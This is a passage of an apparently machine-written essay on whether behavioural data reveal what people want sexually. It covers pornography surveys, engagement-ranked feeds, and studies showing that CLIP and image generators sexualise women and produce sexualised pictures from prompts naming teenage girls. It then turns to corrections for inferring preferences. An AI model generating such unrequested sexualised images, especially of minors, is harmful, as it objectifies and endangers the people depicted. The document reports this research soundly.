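Between 10% and 16% of the men had a religious conflict over what they watched, with or without a loss of control. This leaves out men who object for other reasons, such as how the industry treats performers, and women, who are more likely than men to call viewing wrong but less likely to watch. Still, most of the men showed little sign of conflict, which is strong evidence against assuming that viewers secretly wish they could stop.

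The men whose only problem was moral conflict were no more distressed than others, and no more likely to have sought or considered treatment. Yet *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* cite case studies and clinic records of people who sought help for normal or even low levels of sexual behaviour because it troubled them morally. Both can be true because clinics see only people who seek help, and these may be a small and unusually unhappy part of the 4–8%.

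Asking people whether they are addicted to pornography doesn't identify the same people as asking about symptoms. Széll, Pócs and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement*, used a 2018 online survey of 8,705 Hungarian volunteers (average age 23). About 3.1% called themselves addicted and 4.8% reported at least four of ten symptoms, but only about 150 people were in both groups. Together the two groups made up 6.2% of the sample, or roughly 8% of those who had watched pornography in the past year.

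The Hungarian results also count somewhat against the moral incongruence model. If religious guilt makes people call themselves addicted, the people who did so with few symptoms should have been unusually religious. Instead, they stood out mainly for being male and watching more often. But Széll and colleagues measured how closely people followed religious norms, not whether they disapproved of pornography. The average score was only 2 out of 10, so there may have been too few religious people for an effect to show.

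### Fantasies that people don't want to live out

Research on sexual fantasies gives some idea of how often people enjoy imagining things they would not want to happen. Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre (2015), in *What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?*, surveyed about 1,500 adults in Quebec on 55 fantasies. About 65% of the women and 53% of the men had fantasised about being dominated sexually, and around 30% of each sex about being forced to have sex. Many women who described extreme fantasies of submission said they never wanted them to come true, while most men said they would like to live out theirs.

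Critelli and Bivona (2008), in *Women's Erotic Rape Fantasies*, reviewed earlier research and found that between 31% and 57% of women had fantasies of being forced into sex, and that for 9% to 17% these were frequent or favourite fantasies. In a later study of 355 female students, they found that 62% had had such a fantasy. Of those women, 45% found it entirely erotic, 9% entirely unpleasant and 46% a mixture of the two. A record of these women's fantasies would therefore be a poor guide even to which ones they enjoyed.

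Some fantasies do express wishes. Lehmiller (2018) surveyed 4,175 Americans for *Tell Me What You Want*, and most said they would like to act out their favourite fantasy, although fewer than a third had done so. His result differs from Joyal's partly because he asked about favourites, which are the fantasies people are most likely to want in real life. His participants had also volunteered to answer hundreds of questions about sex. How often a fantasy is a wish seems to depend on what it contains and who has it.

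### Which questions each kind of evidence can answer

Searches and browsing records are better than surveys for learning which material people choose when they are alone and how much time they spend on it. Anonymous surveys now seem about as good for estimating how many people watch at all, and they also reach people who turn off tracking.

Only asking people can establish whether they approve of what they watch, want to watch less, or would want a fantasy to happen. Their answers still need interpreting. A woman who watches pornography every week and tells a pollster that it is wrong may mean it, and may keep watching out of habit. Ince and colleagues included a statement about continuing to use pornography after it had stopped being enjoyable. She may instead be repeating what her church or family taught her and have no wish to stop. Psychiatrists allow for that possibility by not treating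 distress that comes only from moral or religious concerns as grounds for diagnosing compulsive sexual behaviour disorder.

Her disapproval would be better evidence of an endorsed preference if she also expressed it anonymously, held it for years, and tried to act on it. This test isn't conclusive, because shame can also last for years and make someone try to stop. But it is fairer than assuming that the stricter of two conflicting wishes must be the real one. If someone raised to disapprove of pornography reconsiders that belief and keeps it, the belief is as much her own as the desire to watch.

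Most polls don't ask about personal wishes. In 2025, 52% of Americans said pornography should be illegal in most or all cases, according to PRRI's *Americans’ Views on Pornography*. That matches the share who told Pew that viewing it was wrong, but they need not be the same people. Someone can think viewing pornography is wrong but still want it to be legal. People who watch it can also want it banned for the sake of those filmed.

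Asking people whether they are happy with how much pornography they watch comes closer to measuring their endorsed preference. In a survey described in Common Sense Media's *New Report Reveals Truths About How Teens Engage with Pornography*, about 67% of teenagers who had seen pornography felt "OK" about the amount they watched, yet 50% reported feeling guilty or ashamed afterwards. At least 17% therefore gave both answers. A pollster who asked only about guilt would have counted them as wanting to watch less.

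## What systems trained on attention and web data have learned

Social media companies could ask people whether they are happy with what they watch, but their software learns mainly from clicks and viewing time. Recommenders, the programs that choose and order posts in a feed, most resemble the naive learner because developers train them directly on attention. Models that generate text or images resemble it less because they learn only to predict what their training data looks like.

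### Feeds that learn from engagement

In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this kind of ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

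Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random engagement-ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. Users rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones, so a random one would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100. The engagement-ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A naive learner would take the extra time as proof that people preferred the ranked feed.

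What people deliberately choose can also have faults. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It was about as hostile towards that side as before.

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer mismatch. It surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each user's algorithmically selected "For You" feed with posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with the user's values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), this happens because people engage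 more with posts they disagree with. For example, someone who values humility may still want to read a boastful post to argue with it.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes another experiment, in which users chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect. It reports that the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. A post near the top of the engagement feed was about as likely to suit the user's chosen values as one near the bottom.

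Few large platforms rank by engagement alone. Lazar and colleagues describe the usual formula as a weighted sum of predicted engagement, predicted survey answers and scores from software that checks posts against the platform's rules. Only the use of predicted engagement assumes that people want whatever holds their attention. How much the ranking relies on that naive inference depends on the weights, which outsiders usually can't see.

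### Sexualised posts in feeds

None of these studies measured sexual content. The most direct evidence that it attracts engagement is a 2018 note by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, included in correspondence released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). He wrote that photos close to the company's limit on nudity, such as those with revealing clothes or suggestive poses, had received more engagement on average than others. Facebook then changed its ranking to show such photos to fewer people.

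Zuckerberg also wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what is allowed, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. He gave no figures, and he was describing borderline posts in general, so his claim doesn't show that people disliked the near-nude photos. But Facebook did not treat the extra engagement as a reason to show people more of these posts. He also didn't think a stricter limit would solve the problem, because engagement seemed to rise near the limit wherever the company set it.

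Recent evidence about sexualised posts mostly concerns teenagers. *The OnlyFans funnel on social media*, by the research company Revealing Reality, examined TikTok viewing histories from January 2026 that children had downloaded and shared. It reports that TikTok had shown several 14- and 15-year-olds sexualised videos, some of which seemed to direct viewers to adult sites. *TikTok, Instagram and X exposed Latin America's children to violent and sexualised content*, by the campaign group 5Rights Foundation, used test accounts that imitated children in the region. It reports that ordinary use led to such material within minutes.

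These studies show that feeds can deliver sexualised posts to children, but not what share of a feed those posts make up or whether the children wanted them. A test account has no desires, so what a recommender selects for it must come from how the testers used the account, what other people watched, or rules the company set.

A widely reported Instagram figure is even weaker evidence about feeds. In a survey by Instagram's owner, Meta, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images on Instagram that they didn't want to see (Rozen, 2026, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*). The survey dates from 2021 (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that people sent most explicit images in private messages, whose content the feed's ranking does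 not determine.

### What CLIP learned about women

The clearest early evidence about generative systems comes from CLIP, the model that LAION used to match pictures with captions. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine versions of it in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION-400M.

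The first test used standardised photographs of ten women showing anger, sadness or happiness. Each woman appeared both in a black shirt and in a bra. The researchers compared each photograph with captions that named the emotion, such as "angry woman", and captions that did not, such as "woman":

association = average similarity to captions with the emotion − average similarity to captions without it

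They then calculated an effect size:

d = (average association for clothed women − average association for partly clothed women) / standard deviation across all the photographs

An effect size (d) of 0.8 is considered large. When anger was clearly visible, seven of the nine models linked it significantly more strongly to the photographs of clothed women. Five did so for sadness, and most showed no significant difference for happiness. A CLIP-based captioning program also used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed women.

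The researchers also compared non-sexualised photographs of female and male professionals. Relative to the men's pictures, the women's were significantly closer to sexual descriptions than to job titles. This was true for business leaders in eight models, doctors in seven and scientists in three.

Two of the nine models had the same basic design but different training data. The effect for visible sadness was 0.95 in OpenAI's version and 1.61 in OpenCLIP. For happiness it was 0.22 and 1.26. The training data therefore probably matters a lot, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicit pictures, because the two datasets differed in many other ways. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the explicit pictures and once without.

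A simple explanation is that people who publish pictures of partly undressed women rarely mention the women's moods in the captions. If so, CLIP has learned an accurate fact about captions. It is a mistake to use that fact to judge what a woman is feeling, or to treat it as evidence of what viewers want to know about her.

### Sexual images that nobody asked for

Wolfe and colleagues also tested two image generators with prompts that gave only an age between 12 and 18 and the word "girl" or "boy", making 100 pictures for each prompt. A classifier labelled up to 73% of the pictures of girls from VQGAN-CLIP as sexualised, and up to 42% of those from an early version of Stable Diffusion. The share for boys never exceeded 9%. The label covered suggestive pictures as well as pornographic ones.

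Because classifiers can wrongly flag ordinary pictures of women, two of the researchers labelled 200 of the VQGAN-CLIP pictures themselves. The classifier flagged fewer pictures as sexualised than either researcher did, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the gap for that generator.

VQGAN-CLIP adjusts a picture until CLIP scores it as closely matching the prompt. The part that draws the picture was trained on ImageNet, where the audit described earlier confirmed very few explicit pictures. The sexual content therefore probably came largely from what CLIP had learned to match with the word "girl". CLIP could have learned that association from pornography captions that call adult women "girls".

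Newer generators show some of the same pattern. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, made 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "intelligent". For both models, an NSFW detector flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The detector may exaggerate the gap, but Doh and colleagues also saw more exposed skin in the women's pictures when they checked by eye.

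Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for both models. If the gap remained after the filtering, explicit pictures can't be its only cause. The filters may have missed some, but advertisements, fashion photographs and celebrity pictures could also teach a model to show women with more exposed skin.

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model whose developers trained it only on pictures they considered safe for work. The prompts described people's looks and did not ask for nudity. Women and non-binary social media users rated 1,200 of the generated pictures, and the study reports that 22% contained explicit content.

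We can infer little from that share about plain requests. The prompts were chosen to cover both flattering and unflattering features, and language models had expanded many of them into longer descriptions, which may have added sexual details. Raters found pictures of non-binary people, rather than women or men, the most sexualised. Prompts with unflattering features, such as a wide nose, produced more explicit pictures for every gender. That last result probably doesn't reflect demand, because few people would request pornography by describing someone's nose.

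All of these newer models are publicly downloadable. The results may not hold for the image generators in the leading chatbots, which none of these studies tested.

### Do language models misjudge sexual attitudes?

A language model that made the naive inference might overestimate how many people watch pornography or approve of it. None of the studies cited here tested this, so they provide no evidence about the size or direction of any error.

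Researchers could run a simple test by giving a model the wording of Pew's question and asking it to predict the results. Since 52% of American adults told Pew that viewing pornography was morally wrong, a model that predicted 30% would underestimate disapproval by 22 points. Questions about how many people watch pornography would need a separate comparison, because a model could be right about use and wrong about approval.

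A model could answer correctly from memory because Pew's results are online, so the questions should come from surveys published after its training ended. Researchers should also ask about other behaviour that many people criticise, such as gambling. If a model underestimated disapproval of gambling just as much, its mistake would not be specific to sex.

### What later training changes

After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to answer in ways that raters prefer. When a question is ordinary, raters seldom prefer a sexually explicit answer, so the chatbot largely stops giving such answers.

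The usual mathematical description of this training resembles the softmax rule with exposure from an earlier section:

new chance of an answer ∝ original chance × exp(score from the ratings)

Suppose a model gives an explicit answer to 5% of ordinary questions before training on ratings, and the ratings put explicit answers 6 points below the rest. The exponential of −6 is about 0.0025, so the share falls to roughly 0.013%, or one answer in 7,700. This nearly 400-fold drop in explicit answers does not show what the model would predict about how many people watch pornography.

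Two chatbots could therefore behave identically after such training even if one would accurately predict people's sexual attitudes and the other would greatly exaggerate their interest in pornography. A chatbot's refusal to write erotica doesn't show what it has learned about people's desires either, because the refusal may reflect a company's rules, as it did at OpenAI, whose executives knew that many users wanted erotica.

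Developers can also change CLIP's associations directly. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, describe training that moves an unsafe picture away from its own caption and towards the closest safe one. The model incurs a penalty for each picture:

penalty = ln(1 + exp(similarity to unsafe caption − similarity to safe caption))

The penalty is about 0.74 if the similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, and 0.64 if they are swapped. An earlier method with the same aim reduced CLIP's accuracy on standard recognition tests by 22%, and SafeR-CLIP recovered up to 8%. The training makes explicit results less likely, but the formula has no term for how many people want them.

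Engagement ranking therefore does rely on the naive inference, although companies partly correct for it. Image generators can produce unwanted sexual pictures without relying on that inference, because a learned association between words and pictures is enough. Whether language models rely on it remains an open question.

A generator would come closer to the naive inference if its developers trained it on popularity. On CivitAI, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, the explicit share of pictures rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024, according to research cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), and explicit pictures received more engagement than others. If, for example, explicit pictures averaged twice as many likes as others, they would receive 84% of the likes in a collection that was 73% explicit. A developer who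 used likes to measure what people want would be training the generator on the tastes of the site's most active users.

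## Inferring wants from the same data with less error

A developer could give every user the same total weight to keep a site's most active users from dominating. This is one of several corrections that help a learner draw better conclusions from the same records, but most of them need information the records don't contain. The learner should first correct for its classifier's mistakes, as in the section on image datasets, because those mistakes affect every later step.

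### Counting people

In the invented population of 100 people, five made 40 adult visits each in a week, 25 made two each and 70 made none. A learner that keeps each person's record separate would compute a median of zero adult visits per person.

Different ways of giving people equal weight can have different effects. Keeping one conversation per user cut fiction's share of WildChat from 34% to 7.1%, but keeping one visit per person would not change the share of visits that go to adult sites here. If everyone makes 50 visits a week, a random visit from each person would still be to an adult site 5% of the time on average. The five heavy users browse no more than anyone else but make 80% of their visits to adult sites, which we can see only by counting people by how often they visit those sites.

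Counting people requires an identifier that follows one person across devices without combining members of a household. A count of visitors also ignores how strong each person's interest is, since someone who arrived once through a pop-up counts as much as someone who visited forty times. The count also grows with the length of the observation period, as it did in the Italian network study.

### Weighting the people in the log

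Even a perfect count of people describes only the people in the log. If the log has a higher share of men than the population does, the learner can give each woman more weight. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 users are men, and 30 of the men and 2 of the women ask for erotica. Overall, 32% of users ask for it, but 37.5% of the men do and only 10% of the women, so the share would be about 24% in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

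TikTok uses a similar method for surveys in its feed, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*. A model predicts how likely each user is to answer, and TikTok weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, so an answer from someone with a 5% chance of responding counts for 20 people. In a survey about sexual content, TikTok's predictions of users' complaints averaged 15% too high before this correction and 2% too high after it. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, though, the predictions were still 46% too low.

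Weights also can't represent people who never appear. If the only older women in a panel are those who don't mind software tracking them, extra weight makes them stand in for the older women who do mind.

### Separating wants from opportunity

The exposure term in the softmax formula could account for how often people come across adult sites, but logs rarely record what else was on the screen. A platform can measure the effect of exposure by choosing some of what it displays at random. Outsiders have to wait for a change in access, such as Pornhub's withdrawal from some American states.

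A learner can sometimes also estimate the explicit share of the data before it was filtered. In the invented crawl from an earlier section, the word list kept 20 of 200 explicit pages (10%) and 5,400 of 5,800 others (93%). Dividing each number of surviving pages by its survival rate restores the original explicit share of 3.3%. This method requires a sample of what the filter removed, and it fails when almost nothing survives. The last filter in that example left one explicit page, but chance could easily have left none or three, making the estimate zero or three times as high. Even a perfect correction would recover only what publishers had put online.

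Even a complete model of opportunity would not show how much anything benefits people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, choices identify only differences in value between options. A learner could find that someone values an adult site slightly more than a news site without learning whether she gets much from either.

### Asking whether people were glad

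Researchers can link attention to endorsement by asking a small sample of people whether they were glad of what they viewed, then applying the answers to the whole log. In the invented example, suppose each person gives the same answer about all their adult visits and the sample represents everyone exactly. Twenty of the 25 light users and two of the five heavy users are glad of their adult visits. Together they are glad of 20 × 2 + 2 × 40 = 120 visits, or 48% of the 250 adult visits. People are also glad of 80% of their 4,750 other visits, or 3,800.

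| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Adult share of all visits | 250 / 5,000 = 5% |
| People who visited an adult site | 30% |
| People who visited one and were glad | 22% |
| Adult share of the visits people were glad of | 120 / 3,920 = 3.1% |

The answers have to be in the same unit as the log. Of the 30 visitors, 22 (73%) were glad, but applying 73% to the 250 visits would give 183 glad visits, about 1.5 times the actual number. The researchers also need to question the 70 people with no adult visits. Some may want to visit but share a computer, and a correction that starts from visits would count their desire as zero.

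Small samples give imprecise estimates. If the 48% came from 50 random visits in a much larger log, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 62%. Survey responses are also hard to get. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that they are extremely sparse, and *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very few responses to its weekly surveys.

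Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, already uses this kind of calibration. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. A small model learns to predict their answers from the main system's predictions, so it can estimate answers for videos that nobody rated. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the survey model, this rose to 63.2%. Engagement also rose by 5.2% in a test on more than 10 million users, so the results don't show what Meta would do if people were happier watching less.

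What the correction measures depends on the survey question's wording. Content can match someone's interests without leaving them glad they saw it. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another Meta survey that asks whether people intend to return. Someone who has repeatedly failed to give up a site might truthfully answer yes.

### Combining answers with choices

Surveys and logs can also correct each other. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that both choices and ratings mix an item's lasting value, which they call enrichment, with its immediate appeal, or temptation:

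choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = r × enrichment + (1 − r) × temptation

Their key assumption is that r is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. If c is 0.4 and r is 0.8, a video with a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 4 has an enrichment of 2.5 and a temptation of 10. If r were 0.6 instead, the same scores would give an enrichment of −2, meaning the video would leave the viewer worse off.

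The method outperformed simpler ones in simulations and on a set of film ratings. It would be riskier with pornography, because a viewer might be too embarrassed to give a high rating to something she values. If that made r smaller than c, say 0.2, the same two scores would imply an enrichment of 16 and a temptation of only 1.

People differ in whether their choices or their written instructions represent them better. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, choices predicted 74% of people's later decisions, compared with 71% for written instructions. Choices worked better for about half the subjects and instructions for about a quarter. When subjects had to pick one method for themselves, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

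The qualities people say they care about can also be hard to measure with software. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in chatbot answers with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others saw as strong in it, but not answers that scored higher on simple text measures of it. Similarly, a filter that counts degrading words might do little for someone who sincerely asks for less degrading pornography.

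One way to reduce the error is to keep asking users what they want. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube's short videos that prompts users about a video when it can't confidently predict whether they want similar ones. In a ten-day trial, 49.3% of the videos in Compass users' feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% for people who had to adjust their feeds without prompts. The trial had only 15 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

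### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

All these corrections assume something about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this assumption can't be learned from observed behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. A learner sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants, so behaviour alone can't rule out any set of wants. This is true even if the learner can predict exactly what she would do in every situation.

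Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. For a man who visits an adult site every evening, these would be:

- He wants nothing at all, and his planner produces the visits whatever his wants are.
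- He is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he does, including the visits he tries to avoid.
- He is perfectly irrational, always does what he wants least, and hates every visit.

Each is short because it contains little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify when impulse wins and by how much, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is longer. They do prove that any sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length. If the explanation is that he wants to visit and is fairly good at getting what he wants, the opposite is that he wants to stay away and is equally good at acting against what he wants. The naive learner's explanation is close to the second on the list.

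People nevertheless infer each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Surveys need such assumptions too, because answering a question is also behaviour. A learner has to assume that "I wish I hadn't" is better evidence of what someone wants than the click. That assumption is often reasonable, but the data can't prove it. People's accounts of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

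A person's reasoning might reveal what they want when their actions can't. In one of the paper's examples, Alice matches Bob's bet at poker. She may think she has the better hand and want his money, or she may think he has the better hand and want to flatter him by losing. Anyone who could follow her reasoning would know which explanation is right.

Experiments can also help, within limits. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from experience which option to choose. Suppose a site satisfies a man on 40% of visits, but he perceives half of the other 60% as satisfying too. He then perceives the site as satisfying on 70% of visits. If he misjudges every site in the same way, he will behave exactly like an unbiased man with better sites, and nobody could use their visits to tell which man is biased.

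Confirmation bias is easier to detect, because someone who has it discounts bad experiences more when he is already sure that he likes a site. If researchers made the site disappoint him many times in a row, he would tend to stay after an unbiased user would have left. But this test requires deliberately making the site worse, and it doesn't detect every kind of bias.

### Preferences about preferences

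Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking people how they feel about their own tastes. They call something a person likes and is happy to like a "righteous pleasure", and something she likes but wishes she didn't a "guilty pleasure". Her logs could look the same in either case. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly distinguished first-order desires from higher-order desires about which of them to act on, a distinction that *Sexual Self-Determination of Individuals with Intellectual Disabilities* applies to sexuality.

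Ashton and Franklin argue that higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. A recommender could show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it, or warn them how a recommendation might change their tastes. Ashton and Franklin note that having a guilty pleasure doesn't mean wanting to lose it, so a system would have to ask about that separately. They also concede that a recommender might learn to manipulate the higher-order preferences themselves.

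The main objection is that a wish about a desire is just another wish, and someone must decide that it should take priority over the desire. Lyngs and colleagues show how people can make that decision without noticing, through the question they choose to ask. One of their fictional executives would occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to do at that moment, instead of measuring later regret. Someone who enjoys an hour of pornography and regrets it the next morning would pass this test and fail the one based on regret. Letting her choose the test doesn't fully solve the problem, because she might choose differently at night and in the morning. Asking can also change the answer, since, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment*, people often form a preference only when asked for it.

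### Correction as hidden disapproval

A designer who has to decide which wish counts may choose the one that agrees with his own morals. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reviews evidence that people's beliefs about what someone values, and whether he has shown weakness of will, depend on whether they approve of what he does. In a passage in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Joshua Knobe discusses Mark Pierpont, who tried to stop being gay. People's views about which of Pierpont's desires belonged to his true self tended to depend on whether they thought a gay life was worth living. The writer Noah Millman replied that the desire and the repression both came from Pierpont.

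People also tend to assume that the true self is good. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, participants rated other people's true selves, on average, 72 for being good and 27 for being bad. A designer who thinks pornography is bad may therefore see a viewer's regret as sincere and her enjoyment as weakness.

Tests that look neutral can have the same flaw. *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* examines tests based on whether a person would disapprove of his own desire. It finds that they give plausible results only for certain kinds of desire, so they rest on an unstated assumption about which desires are better. Survey wording can also introduce disapproval. One of TikTok's surveys asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and offers "sexually suggestive" as a reason why not. A viewer could enjoy a video and still choose that answer, so the survey is a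 poor measure of whether viewers were glad to see it.

The most useful safeguard is to apply the same correction to every subject. In the invented population, people were also not glad of a fifth of their non-adult visits. If the designer had discounted only the adult visits, the adult share would have been 120 / 4,870 = 2.5% instead of 3.1%.

Designers can also choose the question and the formula before seeing the results, publish the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one, and ask whether people want more of something as well as less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reinterprets people's choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people choose less rationally. A rule like that would stop a designer from calling a choice irrational just because it involves sex.

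Some moral objections to pornography have nothing to do with what viewers want. If a woman in a video never consented to its publication, a designer should record that as a wrong done to her without changing the estimate of what viewers want.
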